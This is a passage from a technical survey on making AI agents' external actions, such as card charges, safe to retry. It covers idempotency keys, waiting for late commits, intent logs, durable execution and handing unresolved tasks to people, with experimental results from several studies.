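Mansoor and colleagues tested their wrapper in a simulator with one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on the two tasks above at three fault levels. The probability of a timeout after the request had been sent rose from 5% at the low level to 35% at the high level. Delayed visibility, partial writes and conflicts with other writers also became more likely. The researchers ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for a total of 300 runs, with the same sequence of random seeds for both methods.

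| Task | Fault level | Runs with duplicates, baseline | Runs with duplicates, wrapper | Task success, baseline | Task success, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
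| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

Four of the six reductions in duplicates were statistically significant at the 5% level; those at the low and medium fault levels of the customer task were not. In the invoice task at the high fault level, the baseline agent succeeded in 96% of runs but left duplicates in 76%, so a test should check more than the final state.

The baseline was weak because it was told to retry failed calls without checking and to omit idempotency keys, whereas the wrapper used both checks and keys. The table therefore compares the complete wrapper with a deliberately careless agent, and a model left to its own judgment might have done better than the baseline.

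Mansoor and colleagues reran the customer task at the medium level with three variants to separate the parts. These runs used a separate configuration, so their figures can be compared only with one another.

| Variant | Task success | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, retry if absent | about 72% | about 28% |

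Checking without retrying did slightly better than checking and retrying. A retry can repair a real failure, but it may also time out or create a duplicate. The gap is too small to show that retries are harmful in general. Most of the gain over the baseline came from the check.

These results come from one model and two workflows with hand-written verifiers. The faults tested did not include late commits, in which a request takes effect after the caller has timed out. After a late commit, the agent can still charge twice, even with a correct verifier and a strongly consistent source.

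### Why read-back fails under late commits

Suppose the agent queries five seconds after its timeout, finds no charge and retries. The table compares a request that the network lost with one that is slow.

| Time | Lost request | Late commit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Harness sends the charge request | Harness sends the charge request |
| 30 s | Agent receives a timeout | Agent receives a timeout |
| 35 s | Query returns no charge | Query returns no charge |
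| 36 s | Agent retries, and the service charges $40 | Agent retries, and the service charges $40 |
| 90 s | Nothing happens | The original request lands, and the service charges another $40 |
| Customer has paid | $40 | $80 |

The query at 35 seconds was accurate in both cases, since no charge existed yet. Li proves that no pattern of checking avoids the problem if the write isn't idempotent, the service doesn't accept an idempotency key, and nobody knows how late a request can take effect.

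Suppose the original request times out at time t₀. It never takes effect in the first world, and it takes effect at t₀ + δ in the second. Suppose also that a policy chooses its actions based only on what it observes, and that in the first world it always completes the task within time T of the timeout.

1. In the first world, only a new request can produce the charge, so the policy must send one by t₀ + T.
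2. In the second world there is no charge to see before t₀ + δ, so until then every query gives the same answer as in the first.
3. If δ > T, the policy has observed the same things in both worlds when the time comes to retry. It therefore retries in the second world as well.
4. The original request then lands on top of the retry, and the customer pays twice.

Li states the condition slightly more cautiously, as δ > T + λ, where λ is the visibility lag. In the timeline, T is about 6 seconds and δ is 60. An agent that queries a hundred times over an hour before retrying is safe from this 60-second delay, but not from a request that lands after two hours. Randomizing the decision to retry doesn't help either, because an agent that observes the same thing in both cases retries with the same probability in both.

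So an agent that never risks a duplicate must leave some tasks unfinished or hand them to a person. Handing a task over helps only if the person can find out something the agent's queries can't show, for example by looking at the requests still waiting inside the billing service.

### How long to wait

The proof fails if there is a known limit on how late a request can land. Suppose the service guarantees that a request takes effect within Δ seconds of the harness sending it, or never. A request sent at time t can then take effect no later than t + Δ, and a query can show the effect no later than t + Δ + λ. An empty answer from that moment on means that the effect is absent, so a retry is safe:

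safe query time = t + Δ + λ.

With Δ = 120 seconds and λ = 5 seconds, the agent should query 125 seconds after sending the request. If the original charge went through at 90 seconds, the query finds it and the agent stops. If the network lost the request, the query returns nothing and the agent retries. The agent can also query earlier and stop if it finds the charge.

Agents can easily make the mistake of waiting only for the visibility lag. If a write request times out after 30 seconds and the agent allows five more for the lag, it may check before a slow request has taken effect. Agents in Li's tests made this mistake when writing to services whose queries lag, and duplicated those writes.

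The contract should state when the bound starts. In Li's proof it runs from the timeout, but in the same paper's waiting policies it runs from the moment of sending. If the 120 seconds ran from the timeout, the safe query time in the example would be 155 seconds. The bound must also cover copies of the request the network might redeliver, and a retry that times out needs its own full wait.

Few services publish such a bound, and none of Li's simulated tools had one. An engineer can't derive one from past response times, because a rare delay may be longer than any seen so far. A service can create one by refusing to carry out a request after an expiry time, but it has to check the time when it commits the effect, not only when it accepts the request. Zhu and colleagues make this distinction for permissions. If a permission expires at 60 seconds and the service checks it only on accepting the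 request, a charge can still go through at 90 seconds.

### Acting while the outcome is unknown

When the agent can't determine the outcome, it may still be able to do useful work, such as a part of the task that doesn't depend on the charge. In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues published a recovery controller for this situation. It chooses among five actions: query, write, wait, compensate for an earlier step, or hand the task to a person.

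The controller keeps a set B of all the states of the world that fit the evidence so far. After an action a and an observation o, it updates the set:

B′ = { f(s, a) : s ∈ B and obs(s, a) = o }.

Here f(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s, and obs(s, a) is what the controller would then observe. The controller discards any state in which it would have observed something different from what it did observe. It may take an action only if doing so adds no violation, such as a duplicate charge, in any remaining state. It can use probabilities to choose among permitted actions, but not to justify a forbidden one. For example, if there is a 1% chance that the original charge is still in progress, the controller may not send a second one without protection against repeats.

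With the bounds from the example, the charge would go like this:

| Time | Evidence | Outcomes still possible | May it retry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | Timeout | Absent, committed, late | No |
| 35 s | No charge found | Absent, late | No |
| 125 s | No charge found | Absent | Yes |

The controller reports completion only when the goal holds in every state it has not ruled out and no pending request could later undo it. This is a stricter condition than the goal being true. In one test the action had taken effect, but the service offered no way to query the result, so the controller could not certify it.

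Zhu and colleagues first ran the decision rules without a language model on 37 simulated cases. The full planner, which looks several steps ahead, certified safe completion in 28 cases, as did three simpler methods, including a fixed rule that prioritizes informative queries. The planner incurred 188 units of simulated fees, compared with 192 for a second set of fixed rules, but took about 9.5 seconds of computation in total, compared with 0.14. On this evidence, elaborate planning adds little once the safety check is in place.

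They then gave the decisions to two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 29 cases each. The same safety check screened every action the models proposed. With only the evidence and a description of the possible actions, the models completed 9 of 58 cases with certification. With the planner's recommended next step also included, they completed 30. Unsafe proposals, all of which the check blocked, fell from 317 to 123, and false claims of completion from 218 to 76. The experiment didn't test advice from the simpler rules, which might have helped just as much.

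The controller depends on information that real services rarely provide. Zhu and colleagues gave it a finite list of everything each simulated service might do, including the possible commit times and the results of later attempts. If a real service does something that isn't on the list, the controller may detect a contradiction and stop, or it may detect nothing and approve an unsafe retry. If the delay has no known limit, the controller treats the request as permanently pending and never certifies the task.

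In that case the agent hands over to a person. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the handover list the requests already sent, the known effects, the possibilities still open, the remaining work and the actions still allowed. For the $40 charge, the person would learn that a request for invoice 1042 went out, that no charge has appeared, and that charging the card again is unsafe until the billing company confirms what happened to the first request.

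## Making repeated requests harmless

When an agent doesn't know whether a charge went through, it has to hand the charge to a person only because the billing service would treat a second request as a second purchase. If the service can recognise a repeat, the agent can resend the request without knowing whether the first one succeeded.

### Setting a value and changing it

An operation f is idempotent if f(f(x)) = f(x), where x is the starting state. Suppose a gift card holds $100 and the agent has to spend $40 of it. The harness could send one of two instructions, and the service might receive it twice.

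| Instruction | Balance at the start | After the first run | After a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the balance to 60 | $100 | $60 | $60 |
| Subtract 40 | $100 | $60 | $20 |

The first instruction is the function f(x) = 60, so applying it twice still gives 60. The second is g(x) = x − 40, so applying it twice gives x − 80.

*Idempotence in math and computing* (Jessitron, 2013) explains that "idempotent" has two senses. In mathematics, a function is idempotent if applying it to its own output leaves that output unchanged, as with the absolute value. In programming, a call is idempotent if repeating it has no additional effect. The two senses agree if the function's input and output are taken to be the stored data, excluding the reply. For example, the first request to delete a record may return "deleted" and the second "not found", but the data is the same after each.

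Some requests are naturally idempotent. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines through its EC2 service, and *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* lists terminating a machine among the actions that callers can repeat without any precaution. Repeating a request to launch a machine, however, may start a second one.

Engineers can often replace an insert with an "upsert", which creates a record if none has the given identifier and otherwise overwrites the existing one. Upserting invoice 1042 twice leaves one invoice. This works only if the caller supplies the identifier, since a database that numbers new records itself would create two invoices. AWS sample code for long-running workflows lets an upsert run several times but turns off retries for a card charge.

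Repeating a plain overwrite or an upsert can erase a change that somebody else made between the two attempts, such as a correction to the customer's delivery address. *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2015) shows that a server crash just before the reply can also lead to this kind of loss.

### Writing only if nothing has changed

A conditional write avoids this by specifying which version of the record it applies to. Suppose the gift card's record is at version 7. The harness sends "set the balance to 60 if the version is still 7", and a successful write raises the version to 8. A repeat then fails because the version no longer matches. If the original request is delayed and the retry arrives first, the service rejects the original. A stale retry also can't overwrite a customer's correction, because the correction changed the version.

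The agent can't tell from a refusal alone whether its first attempt succeeded or another program changed the balance first. If the first attempt succeeded but the agent assumes another program made the change, it will read the new balance of $60 at version 8, subtract 40 again, and send "set the balance to 20 if the version is still 8". The service will accept this, and the customer will have paid twice. To prevent this, the write should also store an identifier for the purchase in the record, so that the agent can check whether its purchase is already there.

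### What the service does with an idempotency key

A new charge or an email has no earlier version to compare, so the service has to remember the requests themselves. Let the state be a pair (b, K), where b is the total that the customer has paid and K is the set of idempotency keys already used. A $40 charge with key k is then

f_k(b, K) = (b + 40, K ∪ {k}) if k ∉ K, and (b, K) otherwise.

After the first run, k is in K, so a second run changes nothing, even though "add 40" is not idempotent on its own. This holds even if other operations run in between, unless one of them removes k from K. A key therefore gives more protection than natural idempotence. If the request to set the address to 12 Elm Street carries a key, repeating it does not overwrite a correction the customer has made in the meantime.

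For the $40 charge, a service could implement this in five steps.

1. Reserve the key by inserting a record that holds the key, a fingerprint of the request and the status "in progress". The database allows only one record per key.
2. Make the charge, store the reply and change the status to "completed", all in one transaction.
3. Send the reply.
4. When another request arrives with the same key, compare its fingerprint with the stored one. If they match, return the stored reply or report that the work is still in progress. If they differ, return an error.
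5. Delete the record when no further repeat can arrive.

An article on DZone stresses that the service has to reserve the key before charging the card. Otherwise, if two copies of a request arrive together, the service could find no record of the key for either one and charge the card twice.

Step 2 has to be atomic. If the service made the charge and crashed before recording it, the next repeat would charge the card again. If it recorded completion first and crashed before charging, every repeat would return "success" for a payment that never happened. In AWS's approach, described in *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* (Featonby, 2021), the service must record the key and make all the related changes as one ACID operation.

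*Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres* notes that making repeated requests harmless is easier when a request changes only data in the service's own database. A billing service that has to call an outside card network can't include the network's changes in its own database transaction. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* recommends passing the idempotency key on to every service that the request reaches. The protection ends at the first service that doesn't accept a key.

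#### What a repeat should return

AWS answers a repeated request with a reply that has the same meaning as the first. Answering "this already exists" would also prevent a duplicate, but Featonby's article points out that the caller couldn't tell whether its own request or an earlier one had created the thing. In the article's example, the first reply to a launch request gives the machine's status as "pending". Repeating the request a few minutes later returns the same machine as "running", and repeating it after somebody has shut the machine down returns it as "terminated", without launching another machine in either case.

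Services differ in how they treat errors. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of the payment company's interface saves the first reply, even if it is an internal server error, and returns it to every repeat. An agent that resends the same key after such an error won't charge the customer twice, but it also won't complete the payment. Version 2, described in Stripe's *API v2 overview*, runs the failed part again and returns a new reply. The tool contract should therefore record how the service treats failures as well as whether it accepts a key.

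A service should return an error when a request reuses an old key with different parameters. Suppose the agent charges $40, gets a timeout, decides the amount should have been $50, and sends the new amount with the old key. If the service returned the stored reply, the agent might report a $50 charge that never took place. Stripe compares the new parameters with the original ones and rejects the request if they differ.

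If two identical requests arrive at nearly the same time, the key is already reserved when the server handles the second, but no reply has been stored. Version 1 of Stripe's API returns a conflict error and doesn't save that error, so the caller can try again with the same key. An agent must not treat this error as a failed charge and start over with a new key.

A key also has a limited scope. According to AWS's EC2 documentation, the same launch request with the same key will start a machine in each geographical region that receives it. A harness that switches to a backup region after a timeout therefore loses the protection against duplicate launches.

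### Forgetting a key safely

Services can't keep every key for ever, and their time limits vary widely. Chargebee recognises a repeat for 30 minutes. Version 1 of Stripe's API may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and version 2 recognises repeats for 30 days. Once a key is deleted or its period ends, a request that reuses it counts as new.

RIFL, a system by Lee and colleagues, is general-purpose software for making remote calls take effect exactly once. They rejected fixed expiry times because a client might lose its connection for longer than the limit and then retry a completed request. The server would execute the request twice, and nobody would detect it. RIFL uses two rules instead of a time limit.

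Under the first rule, the client confirms which replies it has received. Each call carries a client number and a sequence number, and a retry reuses both. Every new call also includes the lowest sequence number for which the client is still waiting for a reply. The server can delete its records for all lower numbers, since the client has no reason to retry those calls.

The second rule deals with clients that disappear. Each client holds a lease, a permission that it must renew regularly, and uses the lease's identifier as its client number. If the lease expires, the server deletes the client's records and refuses any later call made under that lease. The client may still be unable to determine whether its last call took effect, but if it retries the call, it gets an error instead of silently repeating the effect.

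When a call arrives, RIFL classifies it as new, in progress, completed or stale. "Stale" means the client has already confirmed receiving the reply, so this copy is either a mistake or a badly delayed packet. The server saves the record of completion in the same atomic step as the call's effect. If the data moves to another server, the record moves with it, so a retry finds the record there.

In tests on RAMCloud, a storage system that keeps its data in memory, RIFL added 530 nanoseconds to a write that took 13.5 microseconds, or about 4%. Converting an existing operation to use RIFL took fewer than 20 additional lines of code. The guarantee holds only if the client doesn't crash, so an agent that restarts needs a way to recover its identifiers. Public services such as Stripe don't use leases like RIFL's, so a harness has to track those services' time limits itself.

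### Why resending with the same key is enough

Read-back fails while a request is still in progress, but resending the request with the same key still works. Li proves that, under certain assumptions, resending with the same key until the request is acknowledged produces the effect exactly once for all five hidden outcomes of a write.

- Every attempt, including the first, carries the same key and the same request.
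- The service executes each key at most once, even if two copies arrive together.
- The service remembers the key for as long as any copy of the request can still arrive.
- The service acknowledges success only after the effect has committed, and gives repeats the original outcome.
- A batch that stops partway resumes where it stopped when the service receives its key again.
- One attempt eventually succeeds, and an acknowledgement eventually reaches the harness.

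The charge happens at most once because every request that could produce it carries the same key, whether it is the original, a copy that the network redelivered or a retry, and the service executes only one of them. The charge happens at least once because the harness keeps retrying until it receives an acknowledgement, which the service sends only after the charge has committed. By the last assumption, an acknowledgement does arrive. The customer therefore pays exactly once.

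| Hidden outcome of the first request | What the service does next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Finds no record of the key when the retry arrives, and makes the charge | One charge |
| Committed | Returns the stored reply to the retry | One charge |
| Late | Executes whichever copy arrives first, and ignores the other | One charge |
| Partial (five of ten records inserted) | Inserts records six to ten | Ten records |
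| Duplicated | Finds the key when the second copy arrives, and does nothing | One charge |

The assumption about batches matters because a service could recognise the key and still get the result wrong. Running the whole batch again would insert the first five records twice, while returning the stored error would leave the last five missing. A service can satisfy the assumption by saving its progress in the same transaction as each record, or by inserting all ten records in a single transaction so that a partial result can't occur.

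The agent can now retry immediately, even if the original request might still commit late. The proof still depends on a time limit, because a request that arrives after the service has deleted its key will count as new. But if keys last 24 hours, a request has to be more than a day late to cause a duplicate.

### When a language model writes the retry

In conventional software, the program that sent the first request usually also sends the repeat, so it can easily reuse the key. Featonby's article describes how AWS's command-line tool creates a key if the caller doesn't supply one and reuses it for retries. Like the call numbers in Birrell and Nelson's software, this key covers only retries within a single call, so a new tool call from the agent gets a new key.

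Giving the model control of the key creates other problems. When an agent resends an email, it may change the subject from "Receipt for your $40 payment" to "Your $40 receipt". If it keeps the old key, a service that checks parameters will reject the new wording. If it invents a new key, the customer may get both emails.

In Li's tests with late commits, agents retried writes under their original keys 432 times without creating any duplicates. In two other cases, the agent changed the key for the retry, for example by appending "-retry1", and both writes took effect. In another 56 cases, the agent sent the first attempt without a key, and 68% of these ended in duplicates. Adding a key to the second attempt can't help, because the first request is still in progress without one.

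*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested in October 2026 whether models choose the right key when they see two. It used four invented software tasks: starting an automated build, opening an issue, publishing a release and posting a review comment. Each prompt explained that the original call had timed out and a query had found nothing, but that the query might be out of date and the call might still take effect. It also gave the original call's key and stated that the service would recognise a repeat under that key for 24 hours. The model then made a single choice: retry with a key, retry without one, wait, declare the task complete, or leave it unresolved.

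Liu and colleagues scored each decision by whether the evidence justified it, using the rule

permitted = protected ∨ (for every w ∈ W: ended(w) ∧ no effect(w)).

W is the set of hidden situations that fit the evidence. A retry is permissible if a valid key protects it, or if the original attempt has ended without an effect in every situation in W. In the experiment, the original might have failed, might still have been in progress, or might have succeeded without showing up in the query, so only a retry with the original key was justified.

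Some prompts also displayed a second, invalid key, with different descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions with each version of the prompt.

| Description of the extra key | Retried with the valid key | Retried with the invalid key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

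The stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, chose the valid key in all 40 decisions with every version. When Liu and colleagues tried three more phrasings of each description, Luna reused the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions with the "recovery key" phrasings and in 113 of 120 with the neutral ones.

The label "candidate recovery key" suggests using that key, so Luna's choices partly reflect a misleading label. The "unrelated" label made no such suggestion, yet Luna left the task unresolved in 18 of 40 decisions when a safe retry was available. Counting duplicates would have missed these cases, because an unresolved task creates none. It would also have missed some unjustified retries, because a retry with the wrong key creates no duplicate if the original request failed.

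The experiment covered only four tasks, with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off. It doesn't show how often agents encounter stray keys in practice, though these could appear in a tool's log or in an example from another task. The simplest protection is to keep the model from handling keys at all.

### Why the key cannot come from the request alone

A harness could calculate the key by hashing the request, which turns its text into a short code. Identical requests would then get identical keys without help from the model. In the company system that Pan and Hou describe, every tool that changes anything hashes the key fields listed in its descriptor. If the same key appears again within 24 hours, the system returns the first result.

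A key that covers too many or too few fields can cause errors. AWS warns in its documentation for a developers' toolkit that if the key covers the entire request, a trivial change in the technical headers would result in the customer being charged twice. The key in its example covers only the user and the product, but then a customer who deliberately orders the same product again gets the old result and no second product. According to Featonby's article, AWS rejected hashing as a general rule for its own services because someone who sends two identical launch requests may want two machines.

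Adding the time seems to help. Suppose the harness divides the day into five-minute buckets and calculates

key = hash(payload, ⌊t / 300⌋),

where t is the time in seconds. A payment at 12:04:50 falls in the bucket that ends at 12:05:00. If the agent retries at 12:05:10, only 20 seconds later, the retry falls in the next bucket, gets a new key and may charge the customer again. Conversely, suppose the customer asks for two $40 gift cards, and the agent buys one at 12:01 and the other at 12:03. The payloads are identical and so are the keys, so the service returns the first result twice and the customer gets one card.

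A longer bucket makes a retry less likely to get a new key, but makes a second intended payment more likely to get the old one. Suppose the first request arrives at a random moment in a bucket of B seconds. A retry d seconds later gets a new key with probability d/B, and a second intended payment g seconds later gets the old key with probability 1 − g/B, for d and g up to B.

| Bucket length | Retry after 20 seconds gets a new key | Second intended payment after 2 minutes gets the old key |
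|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 33% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 6.7% | 60% |
| 1 hour | 0.6% | 97% |
| 24 hours | 0.02% | 99.9% |

No key computed only from a request's payload and time can distinguish a retry from a second intended payment. If either is sent 20 seconds after the first request, the payload and times are the same, so any formula gives the same key in both cases and is wrong in one of them. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the agent meant to act once or twice, and the request doesn't contain that information.

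For agents, AWS recommends in *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* hashing the workflow's identifier, the task type and the request body together to form a key. Identical payments in different workflows then get different keys. However, the two gift cards still get the same key if the agent buys both in one workflow, and an email still gets a new key if the model rewords it.

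### One key for each intended action

The harness can make repeated requests harmless by assigning one key to each intended action and keeping it for retries. Li suggests the same approach, with the harness replacing any key that the model supplies for a retry.

1. When the agent first proposes the charge, the harness records it as action 17, creates a random key, and saves the key with the exact request before sending anything.
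2. If the call times out, the harness tells the agent that the outcome of action 17 is unknown. It doesn't show the agent the key.
3. If the agent chooses "retry action 17", the harness sends the saved request with the saved key, whatever new wording the agent proposes.
4. The harness creates another key only when the agent declares a new action.

The two gift cards become actions 17 and 18 and get different keys, even if the agent buys them moments apart. A retry of action 17 uses the same key as the first attempt, no matter how late it comes. Stripe suggests random keys, while AWS warns agent developers against creating random keys at the moment of a retry. These recommendations are compatible because a random key works well if the harness creates it once, before the first attempt.

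The agent can still mistakenly declare a new action when it means to retry an earlier one. The harness can catch many such cases by refusing a similar action, such as another charge for invoice 1042, until it has established the outcome of the first. If the business already has an identifier for the intended action, the harness can use that as the key instead of a random one. "Invoice 1042, first payment" would give the same key even if a second agent took over the task, though "invoice 1042" alone would be too broad if the customer pays in instalments. Stripe advises against putting personal details such as email addresses in keys.

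Sometimes the agent needs to change the request, for example because it used the wrong amount. It can do this safely if the first attempt was definitely rejected. If the outcome is unknown, the agent should first resend the original request under its original key to learn what happened, and then correct the result as a separate action.

The harness should store each key's expiry time with the key. Suppose a charge times out on Friday afternoon, the agent asks a person for help, and the person replies on Monday. If the service keeps keys for only 24 hours, it may have deleted this one, and resending the request could charge the customer again. Once the key has expired, the agent should try again only if it has evidence that the original attempt ended without charging the card.

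## Restarting an interrupted agent without repeating its actions

A harness can resend a charge under its saved key only if the key and the request are still available. But the harness itself can crash or lose power in the middle of a task. After a restart, it has to work out from whatever it had stored which actions have already taken effect.

Suppose the harness keeps a list of completed actions and skips anything on the list when it restarts. Charging the card and adding "invoice 1042 charged" to the list are separate steps, and a crash can happen between them.

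| Order of steps | State after the crash | What the restarted harness does | Customer has paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, then record | A charge without a record | Charges again | $80 |
| Record, then charge | A record without a charge | Skips the charge | $0 |

Neither recording a call before making it nor recording it afterward is safe. A billing service can protect its own records by making the charge and recording it in one transaction, but that transaction can't include the harness's list of calls. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness built around a log, accepts that a crash between an effect and its record can leave a call that the provider must reconcile or retry idempotently.

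### Logging the intention first

Databases recover from crashes with a write-ahead log. Before changing any data, the database writes a description of the change to the log, and after a crash it uses the log to finish or undo each incomplete transaction. A harness can similarly log the action it intends to take before it acts and the result afterwards. When it restarts, it finds one of three situations.

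- No intent: the harness never sent the request.
- An intent and a result: the action is finished, and the harness must not repeat it.
- An intent without a result: the action may or may not have taken effect.

The log doesn't settle the last case, but the harness now knows that there is something to settle.

After a crash, a database can always recover because its log contains enough to redo or undo every change. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) point out in *LogAct* that an agent's action may be arbitrary code with no defined way to redo or undo it. In their system, built at Meta, a restarted agent reads its own log, runs exploratory code to find out how far the interrupted action got, and then completes or reverses it. In a test with a long file-checksum job, the agent resumed without redoing any finished work. Computing checksums only reads files, so a mistake would have done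 little harm. Balakrishnan and colleagues say they can't guarantee a clean state after such a recovery because it depends on a model's judgment.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) leaves less to the model. It describes a layer of software between agents and the services they use, which handles each external effect in three stages. The layer first stores the intent and checks permissions in one local transaction ("prepare"), then calls the service ("dispatch"), and then records the outcome ("settle"). After a restart, it abandons the intent if it can establish that dispatch never began. If dispatch may have begun, it marks the outcome as unknown and never blindly repeats the call. Only a receipt or other evidence from the service can change that status, and only if an engineer has written the code to fetch it. Otherwise the task may wait for a person under the label "needs attention". Zhang states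 that this is not an exactly-once guarantee.

Small details can make an intent log fail. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes several that came up in building Crewroom, a desktop harness. Crewroom logs every call with side effects before the tool starts, and after a crash it gives the model the result "outcome unknown, check before repeating".

- Crewroom hands each entry to the operating system but doesn't force it onto the disk. The entry survives if the program crashes, but a power failure may erase it. The harness would then find no intent for a charge that went through, and might make the charge again under a new key.
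- Two copies of the harness may run on the same log, for example if the first was only slow. Crewroom uses a lock file to keep the second one out.
- A tool's own process may outlive the harness, so a call that the log lists as interrupted finishes later. In Crewroom, commands died with the harness in three out of three tests. But when a user pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, the harness reported "aborted before completion" at once, while the command ran on and finished its side effect, again in three out of three tests.

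### Preventing duplicates without learning the outcome

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (November 2026) measured what each safeguard contributes. The harness under test could add an alert to a small database, upsert a support ticket, or move a case to a new status if it had the expected old one. Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses while injecting crashes and other faults, and kept a separate record of what the database actually did. The full harness had an intent log, idempotency keys, and a "reconciliation" step that queries the database after a restart. The results were the same on Windows and Linux.

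| Version of the harness | Repeated effects | Outcome left ambiguous | Effect without a completion record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple versions without these safeguards | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Full harness | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 170 |
| Full harness without the intent log | 0 of 300 | 0 of 100 | 170 of 170 |
| Full harness without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

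The last two versions created no duplicates because both still used keys that the database enforced. But without reconciliation, the harness could not determine after any crash that followed an effect whether the action had happened. Without the log, the harness recovered in 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full harness. The last column is weaker evidence because a harness with no log has nowhere to record completion.

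In further trials with lost or delayed replies, the simple versions repeated every alert and ticket update. The conditional status change took effect only once because the database rejected the second attempt.

With these safeguards, the full harness completed about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version (3 instead of 21 on Windows, and 42 instead of 319 on Linux). Part of the slowdown may come from features unrelated to duplicates, such as tamper-proofing the records, and from the USB drive used in the Windows tests. The full harness also marked an action complete only if it had stored evidence, so when Xu made the evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

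Xu compared one harness with stripped-down versions of itself, so the figures don't show how other harnesses would perform. The tests also used recorded model responses, so every retry repeated the same request, whereas a live model might send a different one.

### Durable execution

Durable execution extends the log from single actions to a whole task. The software stores the result of each completed step. After a crash, it runs the program again from the beginning, but returns the stored results of completed steps instead of repeating them. For example, a program might look up an invoice, charge the card and email a receipt. If the machine crashes before the email, the second run reads the first two results from the log and then sends the email.

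This leaves the step that was running when the machine crashed. AWS's durable execution documentation, *Idempotency and retries*, describes two settings for handling that step.

| Setting | Before the step runs | If a crash interrupts the step |
|---|---|---|
| At-least-once per retry (the default) | The software requests a "start" entry in the log but doesn't wait for it | It runs the step again |
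| At-most-once per retry | The software waits until the log has stored the "start" entry | It reports an interruption instead of running the step again |

Each setting applies to a single attempt, and neither makes the step run exactly once across the workflow. Suppose the charge step uses the at-most-once setting, and the machine crashes just after the step charges the card. The software reports an interruption, which the workflow's retry policy treats as a failure. The workflow then starts a second attempt, which charges the card again, so the customer pays $80 in total.

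AWS therefore recommends turning retries off for such a step. The step will then run at most once, not exactly once as AWS says. If the crash comes after the "start" entry but before the charge, the customer pays nothing, and the log looks the same as it would after a successful charge.

### Storing a message with the change that caused it

A related problem arises when a harness has to update its own data and also send a message. Suppose it marks invoice 1042 as "payment requested" in the company's database and then sends the charge request. If it crashes between the two steps, the database will show that payment was requested even though the charge request was never sent.

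The transactional outbox closes this gap. In one transaction, the harness updates the invoice and adds the charge request to a table called the outbox, so the database keeps both or neither. A separate process reads the table, sends each request and marks it as sent. If that process crashes after sending a request but before marking it, it will send the request again when it restarts. The outbox therefore ensures that each request goes out at least once, and a key stored in the same row keeps any repeat harmless.

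Microsoft's Durable Functions, a durable execution system, works in much the same way internally. Burckhardt, Gillum and colleagues (2021), in *Durable Functions*, describe how a worker finishes a piece of work by sending the storage system

commit(κ, g_in, x_pre, x_post, g_out).

Here κ identifies the workflow or other component, g_in is the set of messages the worker processed, x_pre and x_post are the states before and after, and g_out is the set of messages to send. The storage system accepts the commit only if the state is still x_pre and the messages in g_in are still waiting. It then removes those messages, saves x_post and queues g_out, all in one step. Two workers may do the same work, since nobody can reliably tell a crashed worker from a slow one, but only one can commit it.

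From this rule, Burckhardt and colleagues prove that an application's internal state changes as if each piece of work had run exactly once, despite crashes. Their models with crashes leave out critical sections, which let a workflow lock several pieces of data, and calls to external services. External calls would need a different guarantee, because a retry can send the same call twice and the service will receive both. *Reliable Actors with Retry Orchestration* (2021) points out that the proof assumes a single store that holds everything observable and can update it atomically. An outside billing service breaks this assumption, so the proof doesn't cover the $40 charge.

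### Why a language model is harder to replay

Replay works only if the program makes the same decisions on the second run. Durable Functions therefore requires the code that directs a workflow to be deterministic, and even clock reads must be logged. Language models don't meet this requirement. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that hosted models' outputs vary for the same input even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and that order can change with the number of requests the provider processes together.

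Suppose the model's first reply was a request to charge $40 for invoice 1042, and the harness crashed after the charge. If the harness queries the model again, the new reply might request two instalments of $20, or the same charge with a new key. The log has no result for either request and the billing service has no record of the key, so neither the harness nor the billing service can detect the repeat.

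The remedy is to log each model reply as the result of a step. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) recommends logging every model output and tool response, so that a restarted task can read them back up to the point of failure. The live model then doesn't need to be deterministic, as *Repair or Resample?* (2026) notes, but the rest of the harness does. The log must also include anything else that affected the run, such as user messages. The system described in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) looks up each stored reply by a hash of the request. Its strict mode stops at the first event that differs from the log, which exposes hidden sources of variation, such as clock readings.

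If the harness saves the model's reply before acting on it, a crash before the save is harmless because no action has been taken and the model can choose again. The harness also needs to save the key that identifies each request before sending the request. AWS warns that a random key created outside a logged step changes on replay, so the service can't match the second request to the first.

Balakrishnan and colleagues object that durable execution requires developers to define the workflow in advance, whereas an agent decides each step as it goes. Logging the model's replies resolves part of this objection, because the predefined workflow can be the harness's loop, which requests an action from the model, runs it and repeats, with the model's choices recorded as results. The harness still has no ready-made way to undo the actions the model chose.

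### Rewinding to a checkpoint

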